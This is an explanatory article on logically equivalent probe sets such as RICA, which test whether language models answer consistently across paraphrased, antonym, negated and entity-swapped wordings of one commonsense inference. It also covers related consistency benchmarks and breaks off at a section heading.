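# Logically equivalent probe sets: testing language models for consistency with paraphrases, antonyms and negations

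## What a logically equivalent probe set is

A logically equivalent probe set is a group of test sentences or questions that state one inference in many different wordings. Researchers use such sets to test language models, the programs that learn to predict text and that underlie today's chatbots. The idea is that someone who grasps an inference can recognise it in any wording, so a model that grasps it should answer correctly every time. A much-used example comes from Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *RICA*, and concerns wide objects and narrow gaps. Three of its 24 sentences, all of which open with "A is wider than B", end like this:

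- "so A finds it harder to slip through cracks than B"
- "so B finds it easier to slip through cracks than A"
- "so A is worse at fitting into openings than B"

If A finds it harder than B to slip through cracks, then B finds it easier than A. A crack is a narrow opening, so A is also worse than B at fitting into narrow openings. Each of these three claims implies the others, so a reader who accepted one and rejected another would contradict themselves, whatever they believed about width.

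Each test sentence is a probe, and each wording within the set is a variant. The part before "so" is the premise, and the part after is the conclusion. The set's axiom is the general rule behind it, that wider things slip through cracks less easily. Most of the testing depends on the comparative words, which are "harder", "easier", "worse" and "better".

### Equivalence and entailment

Two sentences are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "No cats are dogs" and "no dogs are cats" are equivalent because no situation could make one true and the other false. A sentence P entails a sentence Q if P cannot be true while Q is false. "Rex is a brown dog" entails "Rex is a dog", but the reverse is not true, since Rex might be black. Two sentences are equivalent when each entails the other. In symbols, P ≡ Q if and only if P ⊨ Q and Q ⊨ P.

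Each wording in a probe set must imply all the others. If the implication ran only one way, a model could accept the weaker sentence and reject the stronger one without contradicting itself. For example, some of the 24 variants use the form "A does not find it easier than B", which is weaker than "A finds it harder than B" because A and B might find it equally hard.

The word "logically" needs some care too. Philosophers separate consequences that hold through the form of sentences alone (through words such as "not", "and" and "if") from consequences that depend on what the other words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* has the example of Peter, who is Greg's mother's brother's son and therefore Greg's cousin. The step is safe, but only for someone who knows what a cousin is. The cracks set is of the same kind. Nothing in the form of the sentences links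 "harder" to "easier", and a logician who wanted to derive one variant from another would have to add a rule such as

Harder(A, B) ↔ Easier(B, A)

as an extra premise. Zhou and colleagues write their axioms in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations, and the cracks axiom comes to roughly Wider(A, B) → Harder(A, B). The equivalences between the variants still rest on English vocabulary, so a model can fail for want of vocabulary as well as for want of logic.

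The axiom is a piece of everyday knowledge, and someone could reject it without contradiction, perhaps by thinking of a wide sheet of paper. But it would be inconsistent to reject it in one wording and accept it in another.

### Different meanings, same truth conditions

Zhou and colleagues describe the 24 variants as "logically equivalent, but semantically different". Sentences can be both if meaning includes more than the conditions that make a sentence true, as many philosophers think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) compares a 40% chance of succeeding with a 60% chance of failing. The two descriptions are true in exactly the same situations, but one is about success and the other about failure, and people who hear the first are more likely to expect a good outcome. Likewise, the variants in the cracks set are meant to have the same truth conditions,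 but "slip through" brings to mind an object that passes and "be blocked by" one that sticks.

This is a reason not to assume that people are immune to wording. But the effect is on what people expect, and someone who felt better about the 40% version would almost certainly agree, if asked, that it leaves a 60% chance of failure. Probe sets test that second kind of judgment. People make mistakes on it too. When 20 volunteers answered a sample of the RICA probes, the majority answer was right on 91.7% of them.

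### Four patterns of answers

The early tests used masked-word models, such as Google's BERT, which fill in a word that the tester has hidden in a sentence. For the cracks set, the tester hides the comparative word and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "harder" or "easier". The table shows four ways of filling in four of the variants.

| Probe | Right throughout | Wrong throughout | Mixed | Same reply to everything |
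|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is wider than B, so A finds it ____ to slip through cracks than B | harder | easier | harder | easier |
| A is wider than B, so B finds it ____ to slip through cracks than A | easier | harder | easier | easier |
| B is wider than A, so A finds it ____ to slip through cracks than B | easier | harder | harder | easier |
| A is wider than B, so B finds it ____ to be blocked by cracks than A | harder | easier | easier | easier |
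| Number right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A model that misses every probe in a long set has to follow each change of wording correctly while applying the axiom backwards, as if wide things slipped through more easily. Its answers are consistent with one another, but all false. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a model can be consistent and still have the facts wrong.

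Although identical, the replies in the column contradict each other. When A is wider than B, the model's replies imply both that A finds the cracks easier than B and that B finds them easier than A. This failure was typical in 2020. Zhou and colleagues found that models were heavily biased towards positive words such as "more" and "easier", and were much more accurate when one of these was the right answer than when "less" or "harder" was. About half of the probes call for the positive word and half for the negative one, so a model with this bias gets about half of them right regardless of the rest of the sentence.

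The mixed column also scores two out of four, but the fault is different. These replies would fit a model that attaches "harder" to whatever is called A and "easier" to whatever is called B. Averaging over single probes would not distinguish the two models.

### Why one correct answer is weak evidence

Random guessing between two possible words gets one probe right half the time. If the guesses are independent, it gets all 24 variants right about once in 17 million attempts (2²⁴ = 16,777,216). Shortcuts are a greater concern, because models do not guess at random. A model that always prefers "easier" will always be right about B, so repeating that one probe would never reveal the shortcut.

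Most testers would accept less evidence than this from a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is reasonable for people but risky for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, fairly predictable ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or an invalid use of the concept, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is then a minimal set of items S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A model's interpretation may not be one that a human could have, so it may agree with f* on all of S but differ from it elsewhere. The paper calls this "potemkin" understanding, after the villages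 that were only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example in a little over a quarter of cases, where guessing would have been wrong in half, and they failed in about 40% of attempts to produce or edit an example. The argument still applies here, although the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and defining a term is a different task from drawing an inference. A person who correctly completes the sentence about A can presumably complete the one about B, but a tester has to check whether a model can.

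More recent tests show why the check is still worth making. Chat models reply to messages, so a tester can put the inference to them as a question. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested several chat models on 350 sets of five questions, each made up of a base question, such as whether cats are mammals, and four controlled rewrites of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the sets. In 135 sets, it therefore got the base question right and at least one rewrite wrong. The gap varies between chat models, and OpenAI's o4-mini got all five questions right in 96.9% of the sets.

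A model can be equally accurate on two versions of a test and still answer them inconsistently. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) describes a model that misjudges two of ten examples in the original version and a different two after the tester swaps the inputs. Its accuracy is 80% on both versions, but its answers disagree on four of the ten examples. The possible gap between accuracy and consistency widens with the number of variants. If a model is tested on many sets of 24 variants, it might have an item accuracy (the share of single probes answered correctly) of 98%. Its set-level score (the share of sets with every variant right) is then also 98% if the errors are concentrated in as few sets as possible, but 52% if each error falls in a different set.

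### Where the method comes from

Zhou and colleagues first published their work in May 2020 under the title *Can BERT Reason? Logically Equivalent Probes for Evaluating the Inference Capabilities of Language Models*. It had 60 axioms about materials, physical properties and social life. Each axiom had 24 variants, made by combining eight phrasings of the conclusion with three arrangements of the two entities. Filling each variant with ten pairs of names gave 60 × 24 × 10 = 14,400 probes. The entities are novel, with invented names such as "prindag" and "fluberg". A model's training text may include the fact that elephants are wider than mice, but it includes nothing about prindags, so the model has to work from the premise.

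The 2021 revision gave the benchmark its present name, RICA, short for Robust Inference using Commonsense Axioms, and greatly enlarged it, with about 257,000 automatically generated statements, of which human annotators checked 10,000. A smaller collection of some 1,600 statements on 80 axioms still uses the 24-variant scheme, with rewordings written by people. Before any extra training, BERT, RoBERTa, ERNIE, BART and GPT-2, all leading models of the period, scored around 50% on both the checked and the human-written material, which is what guessing would give. A model counts as understanding an axiom only if it performs as well as people do on all of that axiom's probes.

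### Other tests of consistency

In 2025, Novikova and colleagues found that researchers still had no agreed definition of "consistency". Jang and colleagues provide a useful taxonomy in BECEL. They define consistency as a model's ability to make decisions that do not contradict its own belief, meaning whatever the model treats as true, and divide it into semantic, logical and factual consistency.

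Semantic consistency means giving the same answer to texts with the same meaning, and the paraphrase variants of a probe set test it. Logical consistency has four subtypes. Negational consistency requires a different answer when a text's meaning is reversed, and the negation and antonym variants test something close to this. Symmetric consistency requires the same answer when two inputs are swapped, f(x, y) = f(y, x), for example when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The cracks set instead uses an asymmetric relation, "wider than", so the comparative word has to flip when A and B are swapped in the conclusion, and a model that ignored their order would fail. Transitive consistency (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z) needs a chain of at least two steps, which the cracks set does not have. Additive consistency applies to classifiers, and requires that if two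 texts are each labelled "sports", the combined text is too. Factual consistency is agreement with common facts or with a given text, and the use of novel entities keeps facts about particular things from affecting the test.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Jang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. It changed its answer on 8.4% of items after a harmless rewording, but failed to change its answer on 84.2% after a rewrite that gave one sentence the opposite meaning. Testing with paraphrases alone would have missed this second problem. Similar categories are still in use. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) sorts its tests into transitivity, forward implication, negation consistency and mutual exclusivity.

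Contrast sets are similar to probe sets. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed them a month before the BERT paper. An expert makes a small edit to an item from an existing test, which typically changes the right answer. For example, one item pairs a true sentence about two chow dogs with photographs that show them face to face. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes the sentence false. As with a probe set, a model passes only if it gets every item in the group right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

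Contrast sets test whether a model notices a change that matters, while equivalent variants test whether it reacts to one that doesn't. In practice the two overlap. The cracks variants keep the whole sentence true while the missing word alternates between "harder" and "easier". Gu and Chen likewise combine rewrites that preserve the right answer with rewrites that reverse it. Mixing them is useful because a model that always gives the same reply could get full marks on a set whose right answer never changed.

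## Writing the paraphrase, antonym and negation variants

To build their probe sets, Zhou and colleagues chose a few logical building blocks, combined them into general templates, filled the templates with everyday knowledge to get axioms, and worded each axiom in many ways. Because they started from logic, they could work out the right answer to every wording by rule. Someone who wrote 24 sentences about cracks without this structure would have to judge each one separately.

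### Three predicates and five templates

The building blocks are three predicates, which are statement forms with gaps for particular things:

- PROP(A, m, x) means that property m of A has the value x, for example that the width of A is x.
- REL(A, B, n) means that A stands in relation n to B. REL(A, B, parent) means that A is B's parent.
- CMP(x, y) means that x is more than y, or that x is less than y.

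Zhou and colleagues picked these three because databases of everyday knowledge are full of properties and relations, and because English has many ways to word a comparison.

A template joins predicates with the logical symbols ∧ ("and"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if ... then"). Four of the five templates have the same kind of conclusion, which is that A has more or less of some quality q than B:

PROP(A, q, u) ∧ PROP(B, q, v) ∧ CMP(u, v)

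These four differ only in the premise. The fifth is about the order of events.

| Template | Premise in logic | Example of a premise | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PROP(A, p, a) ∧ PROP(B, p, b) | A is made of glass and B of stone | A is more transparent than B |
| 2 | REL(A, B, r) | A is B's priest | A spends more time praying than B |
| 3 | PROP(A, p, a) ∧ ¬PROP(B, p, a) | A makes the varsity team and B does not | A is more skilled than B |
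| 4 | PROP(A, p, x) ∧ PROP(B, p, y) ∧ CMP(x, y) | A can concentrate more than B | A is more effective than B |
| 5 | an event that involves A | A was eating dinner | A was hungry before eating dinner |

The cracks axiom comes from the fourth template, where p is width and q is the difficulty of slipping through cracks. The full axiom is that if the width of A is x, the width of B is y, and x is more than y, then slipping through cracks is more difficult for A than for B. The fifth template has only one entity and uses a word about time ("before") in place of the comparative word.

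### Filling the templates

A template becomes an axiom when its gaps are filled. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps from what they call knowledge tables. The table for the second template lists relations in one column and comparisons in the other. For example, a priest prays more, a doctor takes more care, a parent is older, and a teacher is more informed. Each row gives one axiom.

Two public databases can supply such rows. ConceptNet stores everyday facts as links between ideas, for example that a priest can pray. ATOMIC stores what people tend to infer from events, such as that someone who forces something on another person is pushy.

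For the larger 2021 version, the team wrote eleven search strategies that drew on both databases and on lists from Wikipedia. One strategy was to take a material from a list, look up one of its properties in ConceptNet (glass is clear), and look for a second material without it (wood). Another was to sort places by latitude to infer that a place on the equator is hotter than one near the pole. The strategies produced about 43,000 axioms, so each axiom accounts for roughly six of the 257,000 statements.

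One strategy for animals and three for events in ATOMIC each produced about 10,000 axioms, or about 40,000 of the 43,000. The two strategies that compared physical objects, as the cracks axiom does, produced only about 100 each. So the generated axioms are mostly about how people behave and where animals live. Some are axioms a person would be unlikely to think of, such as one whose conclusion is that a fish is more likely than a horse to be at the bottom of the sea.

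The 10,000 statements that people checked came from about 1,700 axioms. The 1,600 statements that people wrote are better balanced, with 30% about physical properties, 30% about materials, 30% about social life and 10% about time. That total would match 60 axioms with 24 variants each and 20 axioms about time with eight each (1,440 + 160 = 1,600). An axiom about time has no second entity to swap with the first, which would explain why it has only a third as many variants.

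### Names and sentences

Next, A and B need names. Zhou and colleagues made theirs from random strings of three to twelve characters. Even such a name can carry a hint, because models split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that they do know, and a piece might happen to mean something. In a probe about width, a random name that ended in "thin" could push a model towards one answer. With ten pairs of names for every variant, as in the 2020 set, accidents of this kind tend to average out. (Whether invented names put models off in general is a separate question, which the team tested by using common first names instead.)

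The logical form also has to become an English sentence. For the 2020 set, the team wrote sentence templates by hand and filled in the words. This would have taken too long for the 43,000 axioms in the 2021 version, so they trained BART, a text-to-text model, on 200 pairs of logical forms and sentences. BART then turned expressions like More(clear(A), clear(B)) into English comparisons. People still wrote the sentences for the small hand-written set.

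### The seven operators

Zhou and colleagues use the term "linguistic operator" for a fixed kind of change to a phrase in the sentence. The three basic operators are negation, which adds "not", antonym, which substitutes an opposite, and paraphrase, which substitutes a phrase with a similar meaning. The other four combine these. Their example is the phrase "fit into", from the axiom that if A is smaller than B, A is more likely to fit into B.

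| Operator | What "fit into" becomes |
|---|---|
| Negation | not fit into |
| Antonym | contain |
| Paraphrase | put into |
| Paraphrase inversion (a paraphrase of the antonym) | hold inside |
| Negation antonym | not contain |
| Negation paraphrase | not put into |
| Negation paraphrase inversion | not hold inside |

Before any swapping of the entities, the eight forms in each probe set cover every combination of three yes-or-no choices (2³ = 8): whether to negate, whether to use an antonym and whether to paraphrase. The original wording is the form that does none of these.

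In a probe set, an "antonym" is any phrase that reverses the comparison, even if it isn't a true opposite in the way that "innocent" is the opposite of "guilty". For example, "contain" describes the same situation as "fit into", but from the side of the container. If A is smaller than B, A is more likely to fit into B and less likely to contain it, so replacing "fit into" with "contain" means changing "more" to "less".

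### The counting rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for the comparative word in any variant. Each negation reverses the word and so does each antonym, while a paraphrase leaves it alone. Two reversals cancel out. If the comparative word in the original sentence has the sign s₀, which is +1 for a positive word (easier, better, more) and −1 for a negative one (harder, worse, less), then the word in a variant with n negations and a antonyms has the sign

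s = s₀ × (−1)^(n + a)

The table shows the rule applied to the cracks axiom. Every sentence begins with "A is wider than B, so" and keeps the entities in their original order.

| Form | Conclusion | n + a | Right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A finds it harder to slip through cracks than B | 0 | harder (negative) |
| Negation | A does not find it easier to slip through cracks than B | 1 | easier (positive) |
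| Antonym | A finds it easier to be blocked by cracks than B | 1 | easier (positive) |
| Paraphrase | A is worse at fitting into openings than B | 0 | worse (negative) |
| Paraphrase inversion | A is more impeded by small openings than B | 1 | more (positive) |
| Negation antonym | A does not find it harder to be blocked by cracks than B | 2 | harder (negative) |
| Negation paraphrase | A is not better at fitting into openings than B | 1 | better (positive) |
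| Negation paraphrase inversion | A is not less impeded by small openings than B | 2 | less (negative) |

"Positive" describes the word, not whether the outcome is good for A. "More" is a positive word even in "more impeded", which describes a bad outcome for A.

Four of the eight right words are positive and four are negative. Any axiom would give this split, because negation and antonyms each reverse the right word, and half of the four ways to use or omit them involve an even number of reversals. In the axiom about glass and stone, the original word is positive ("A is more transparent than B"). The antonym gives "less opaque", the negation gives "not less transparent", and the two together give "not more opaque".

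Writers can also use the rule to check their variants. If a variant sounds right with a word that the count rules out, either the writer has made a mistake or the supposed antonym does not reverse the comparison.

The last choice is where to put the "not". In the cracks set, it comes before the whole comparison ("does not find it easier"), which is why those variants allow for a tie. In the "fit into" illustration, it negates only the phrase being compared. Being more likely to fit is the same as being less likely not to fit, so this placement keeps the two sentences equivalent even when there are ties. But "less likely not to fit" is harder to read, and many phrases have no natural negation of this kind.

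### "Not" plus an antonym

The double reversal is interesting enough to have a test of its own. In English, adding "not" to a sentence usually gives its opposite, and so does replacing an adjective with its antonym. Doing both brings back something close to the original meaning. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, made a test called SemAntoNeg out of this. The input might be "I'm guilty", and the model has to pick the sentence with the same meaning from these three:

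- I'm innocent
- I'm not guilty
- I'm not innocent

The third option is correct and looks least like the input, since the first changes only the adjective and the second only adds "not".

Vahtola and colleagues built the test partly by machine. They began with 1.5 million sentence pairs from Opusparcus, a collection of paraphrases taken from subtitles, and kept the about 7,500 pairs in which exactly one sentence had a negation. Many of these, such as "Aren't you cold?" and "Are you cold?", were unsuitable because they contained no antonyms. The team therefore kept only the 1,317 sentences that had both the word "not" and an adjective. A program looked up an antonym for each adjective in WordNet, a database of words and the relations between them, and used it to write the three options.

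The team then read every sentence, corrected grammar that the substitution had broken ("a evil idea"), and removed false opposites such as "hungry" and "thirsty". The remaining 788 groups have four sentences each, and each sentence is the input once, which gives 788 × 4 = 3,152 items.

Vahtola and colleagues tested 114 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Search engines and similar software use these models to find texts with related meanings. A model's answer is the option whose embedding is most similar to that of the input. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as directions in space. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Each model's results depended heavily on the tasks used in its final training.

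| Final training | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another | 66.6 | 93.6 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.03 | 79.9 |
| General purpose | 1.9 | 81.2 |

Surprisingly, training on paraphrases prepared models poorly for SemAntoNeg, a paraphrase test. Vahtola and colleagues suggest that paraphrase collections consist mostly of synonyms, so a model can do well on them without learning much about negation. Collections of entailments and contradictions contain more negation, but the benefit of training on them may be narrow. A version of BERT trained on entailment scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but only 75.9% on an ordinary paraphrase test, where the best specialised models score above 90%.

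A score of 1.9% is far worse than guessing, so the model must be choosing the wrong answer systematically. The worst paraphrase models nearly always picked the option that differed from the input by a single "not". They seem to have assumed that sentences with mostly the same words have the same meaning.

The best models failed on other items, partly because of flaws in the test. All twelve got the same 105 items wrong, and 70 of those used "possible" and "actual" as antonyms. WordNet lists them as a pair, but hardly anyone would say "No, that's actual" to mean "No, that's not possible". Another 17 opposed "the same" to "the other". SemAntoNeg is also narrow. It only uses adjectives, and "good" is in more than 270 of the inputs. A simple program that counted reversals could solve it, so the team meant it for testing models that had not been trained on it.

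More recent embedding models do better but still make many errors. Cao (2025) tested eight popular general-purpose models on SemAntoNeg in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, and they averaged 58.6%. Two older models averaged 33.3%, the same as guessing. Of three embedding models built on large language models, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 81.8% and the other two scored less than 60%. All of these models scored below the best entailment-trained model of 2022.

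Cao also found that much of the missing information was already in the embeddings. Some of the numbers in an embedding change more with negation than others, and giving these more weight in the comparison raised the average of the eight models from 59% to 74%. This required only 200 training examples and no change to the models. So "not" and the antonym do affect the embedding, but the topic of the sentence normally has a much larger effect.

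### Shared words

The weak models in SemAntoNeg took a shortcut that can easily affect a new probe set too. People negate a sentence by adding a word or two and keeping the rest, but they replace most of the words when they paraphrase. In a carelessly written set, the sentences that look like the original will therefore tend to be the false ones. A model could then pass by preferring wording that differs from the original, or fail by preferring wording that resembles it, and either way the score would be a poor measure of how well it understands the meaning.

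Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this effect. Overlap was calculated as the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Edits that reversed the meaning had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewordings about 0.06. Frias then tested nine embedding model set-ups on two tasks. When the test contained only high-overlap reversals and low-overlap rewordings, every reversal was scored as closer in meaning to the original than every faithful rewording in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task. Once overlap was balanced, the same models ranged from slightly worse than guessing to fairly good. The corpus has only 80 pairs, all by one author, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the cause lies in how people write and should affect other test sets.

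The remedy is to have sentences of all four kinds: true and similar to the original, true and different, false and similar, false and different. The eight forms can provide these if each one appears with the right word and with the wrong word. Here are four conclusions about cracks, along with their overlap with "A finds it harder to slip through cracks than B":

| Conclusion | True or false | Overlap |
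|---|---|---|
| A does not find it easier to slip through cracks than B | true | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| A is worse at fitting into openings than B | true | 3/16 = 0.19 |
| A finds it easier to slip through cracks than B | false | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| A is better at fitting into openings than B | false | 3/16 = 0.19 |

The negation variants supply the true sentences that look like the original. If the set had only paraphrases, every true variant would look different from the original, and the most similar sentence would be false. The balance is still imperfect, since 0.82 is well above 0.57. The balance is also easy to get wrong. Frias's first hand-written corpus failed a check for this fault, and Frias matched the overlap sentence by sentence for the published one.

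### Rewrites that depend only on logical form

Unlike the operators above, which depend on English vocabulary, some rewrites depend only on logical form, so they work whatever the sentence is about. Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, call these logical paraphrases and use contraposition and two distributive rules. Gu and Chen use contraposition, double negation and De Morgan's laws.

| Rewrite | Formula | Example |
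|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | p → q ≡ ¬q → ¬p | "If Charlie is tall, Erin is kind" becomes "If Erin is not kind, Charlie is not tall" |
| Double negation | p ≡ ¬¬p | "The ground is wet" becomes "It is not the case that the ground is not wet" |
| De Morgan's laws | ¬(p ∧ q) ≡ ¬p ∨ ¬q and ¬(p ∨ q) ≡ ¬p ∧ ¬q | "Charlie is not both tall and kind" becomes "Charlie is not tall or not kind" |
| First distributive rule | (p → q) ∧ (p → r) ≡ p → (q ∧ r) | "If Charlie is tall, Erin is kind, and if Charlie is tall, Gary is smart" becomes "If Charlie is tall, Erin is kind and Gary is smart" |
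| Second distributive rule | (p → q) ∧ (r → q) ≡ (p ∨ r) → q | "If Charlie is tall, Erin is kind, and if Gary is smart, Erin is kind" becomes "If Charlie is tall or Gary is smart, Erin is kind" |

The second distributive rule is easy to get wrong if you go by how the sentence sounds. The "and" between the two rules has to become an "or" inside the merged one. "If Charlie is tall and Gary is smart, Erin is kind" is a weaker rule, because it doesn't cover cases where only one of the two conditions holds.

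Replacing a rule with its contrapositive keeps the right answer the same but adds steps to the reasoning. Suppose that it is raining, and that the rule is "if it is raining, the ground is wet". The conclusion that the ground is wet follows in one forward step. With the rule "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the reader has to assume that the ground is dry, infer that it is not raining, notice that this contradicts the facts, and reject the assumption.

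The cracks axiom also has a contrapositive: if A does not find it harder than B to slip through cracks, then A is not wider than B. RICA has no variant of this type, and simply reversing one of its sentences would not produce one. The sentence "A is wider than B, so A finds it harder ..." asserts that A is wider, whereas the contrapositive is a general rule that does not specify which is wider. To include it, a writer has to use "if" and supply the fact separately, as in the question about rain.

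Double negation follows the counting rule, with "yes" and "no" in place of the comparative word. Gu and Chen ask whether cats are mammals with no negation (yes), with two negations (yes) and with three (no). Their "negation flip" adds a single "not", which reverses the answer. Another rewrite puts the sentence into the passive voice, which leaves the logic unchanged and so serves as a control. If a model gets a contrapositive wrong but the passive right, new wording alone did not cause the mistake.

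In Gu and Chen's 350 sets, double negation and the negation flip are always possible, but contraposition appears in 290 and De Morgan's laws in only 50, because those laws need an "and" or an "or". Gu and Chen use some of the rewrites' names loosely. For example, one rewrite they list as a contrapositive asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. It has the same right answer as the base question, but it has no "if P then Q" to turn around, and "incorrect" and "not" make it closer to a double negation. This loose naming matters when comparing scores for contraposition and double negation.

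A program can carry out such rewrites reliably. The generator that Sanyal and colleagues wrote stores each rule as a formula, changes the formula, and then translates it into English with frames such as "If p then q" and "q if p". The formulas guarantee the equivalence, but the English is narrow and rather odd. The program arbitrarily describes people called Charlie and Erin as tall, round or kind, and it may make Bob someone's daughter because it does not match names to family roles.

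### Hand-written and automatic variants

Paraphrases are harder to generate by rule, because no formula will turn "slip through cracks" into "fit into openings". Researchers long paid people to write them, but since about 2023 they have mostly used language models.

Language models can write paraphrases for far less money than crowd workers. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, repeated an experiment in which Larson and colleagues had paid crowd workers to reword questions for a bank, such as when it is open. ChatGPT, given much the same instructions, did the job for about one six-hundredth of the price. In *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote one paraphrase of every query in the experiments, including the training data, for $10.22 in total. The prompt required exactly the same meaning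 without nearly identical wording.

Human judgment costs more, even when people only check machine-written sentences. Zhou and colleagues paid 6 cents for each judgment, which took about 20 seconds. With two people per statement, a first check of 10,000 statements comes to $1,200. Checking all 257,000 at the same rate would have cost about $31,000, which may be one reason most went unchecked.

Cegin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's paraphrases were more varied than those written by crowd workers. ChatGPT's contained 1,218 different words and the crowd's 946, although the crowd had produced slightly more sentences. ChatGPT's sentence structures also varied more. Turning one sentence's grammatical tree into another's took an average of 19.0 changes for ChatGPT and 13.7 for the crowd. However, ChatGPT repeated itself more often, and about 5% of its paraphrases were odd in style, usually because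 they were too formal. Falcon-40B, an open model of the time, was much worse. Even after duplicates were removed, about a quarter of its output was useless, and some of it answered the question instead of rewording it.

To get more variety, Larson and colleagues forbade words that earlier paraphrases had overused. This also works on models. It increased ChatGPT's vocabulary from 1,218 to 1,656 words, although its sentence structures became no more varied. ChatGPT still used forbidden words in about 9% of cases when there were three on the list and in 17% when there were six. For the cracks set, one could forbid "slip", "cracks" and "fit", and discard any sentence that still contains them.

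Paraphrases that are valid for another task may not be close enough in meaning for a probe set. Cegin and colleagues counted all of ChatGPT's paraphrases as valid, but they were preparing data for software that sorts customers' questions by purpose, so a paraphrase only had to keep the purpose. One paraphrase about opening hours was "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" A customer who asks this probably wants to know the opening hours, but staff often arrive before the doors open, so the question may have a different right answer. In a probe set, a model that correctly answered both this question and the original would then look inconsistent.

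Researchers therefore now generate many candidates and filter them. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from six existing tests, with instructions that varied both structure and style. They removed near-copies and kept only the rewordings that other language models judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with those judgments on 97–98% of a sample. The team then dropped questions with fewer than five surviving versions. The remaining questions had a median of between seven and ten versions, depending on the test, about as many as the eight forms in RICA.

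Such a pipeline produces only paraphrases. Every version of a question has the same right answer, so the set lacks the alternation between "harder" and "easier" that exposes a model with one fixed reply. Hand-written sentences add variety that RICA's own generator lacked, since models trained on its generated statements became no better at the hand-written ones. But writing 24 sentences by hand for each axiom is slow. A sensible approach is to use the counting rule to fix the eight forms and their right words, then have a language model reword each form separately, with an instruction not to change the negation or the comparative word.

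## Swapping the two entities in the premise or the conclusion

The eight forms of the cracks axiom all start from "A is wider than B" and draw a conclusion about A. Zhou and colleagues get from eight variants to 24 with what they call the asymmetry operator. It makes the two entities trade places in either the premise or the conclusion, and reverses the comparative word to keep the rule true. The original wording then comes in three orders:

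| Order | Sentence | Right word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A is wider than B, so A finds it ____ to slip through cracks than B | harder |
| Asymmetric premise | B is wider than A, so A finds it ____ to slip through cracks than B | easier |
| Asymmetric conclusion | A is wider than B, so B finds it ____ to slip through cracks than A | easier |

The other seven forms go through the same three orders, and 8 × 3 = 24. The counting rule needs one more term for this. If the entities have traded places in k halves of the sentence, the sign of the right word is

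s = s₀ × (−1)^(n + a + k)

For example, "B is wider than A, so A does not find it ____ to be blocked by cracks than B" contains one negation, one antonym and one swap. These three reversals change the correct word from "harder" in the original to "easier". Half of the correct words are positive for each order of the entities, so the full set has twelve positive and twelve negative words.

### Proving the equivalence

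The proof depends on the fact that "easier" is the converse of "harder". The converse of a relation is the same relation described from the other end. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, define the converse R⁻¹ of a relation R by

R⁻¹(x, y) ↔ R(y, x)

"Child of" is the converse of "parent of", and comparatives come in converse pairs too.

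Let W(x, y) mean that x is wider than y, H(x, y) that x finds it harder than y to slip through cracks, and E(x, y) that x finds it easier. The converse rule is then E(x, y) ↔ H(y, x), and the axiom is

∀x ∀y (W(x, y) → H(x, y))

where ∀x ∀y means "for any two things x and y".

Proving the conclusion swap equivalent to the axiom takes one step. "A is wider than B, so B finds it easier than A" has the general form ∀x ∀y (W(x, y) → E(y, x)). By the converse rule, E(y, x) is equivalent to H(x, y), and substituting H(x, y) gives the axiom.

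The premise swap, "B is wider than A, so A finds it easier than B", takes two steps:

1. Its general form is ∀x ∀y (W(y, x) → E(x, y)).
2. The converse rule turns E(x, y) into H(y, x), which gives ∀x ∀y (W(y, x) → H(y, x)).
3. Exchanging the letters x and y throughout gives ∀x ∀y (W(x, y) → H(x, y)), which is the axiom.

Exchanging the letters does not change the meaning because, in a statement about any two things, the letters are only placeholders. If B is wider and the cracks are easier for A, then they are harder for B, so they are still harder for the wider thing. Each step also works in reverse, so the three sentences entail one another.

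The same steps are valid with a "not" in front of the comparison, so the three orders of a negated form are equivalent to one another. The negated forms are still not equivalent to the other forms, because the two entities can be tied.

### Why the names have to be invented

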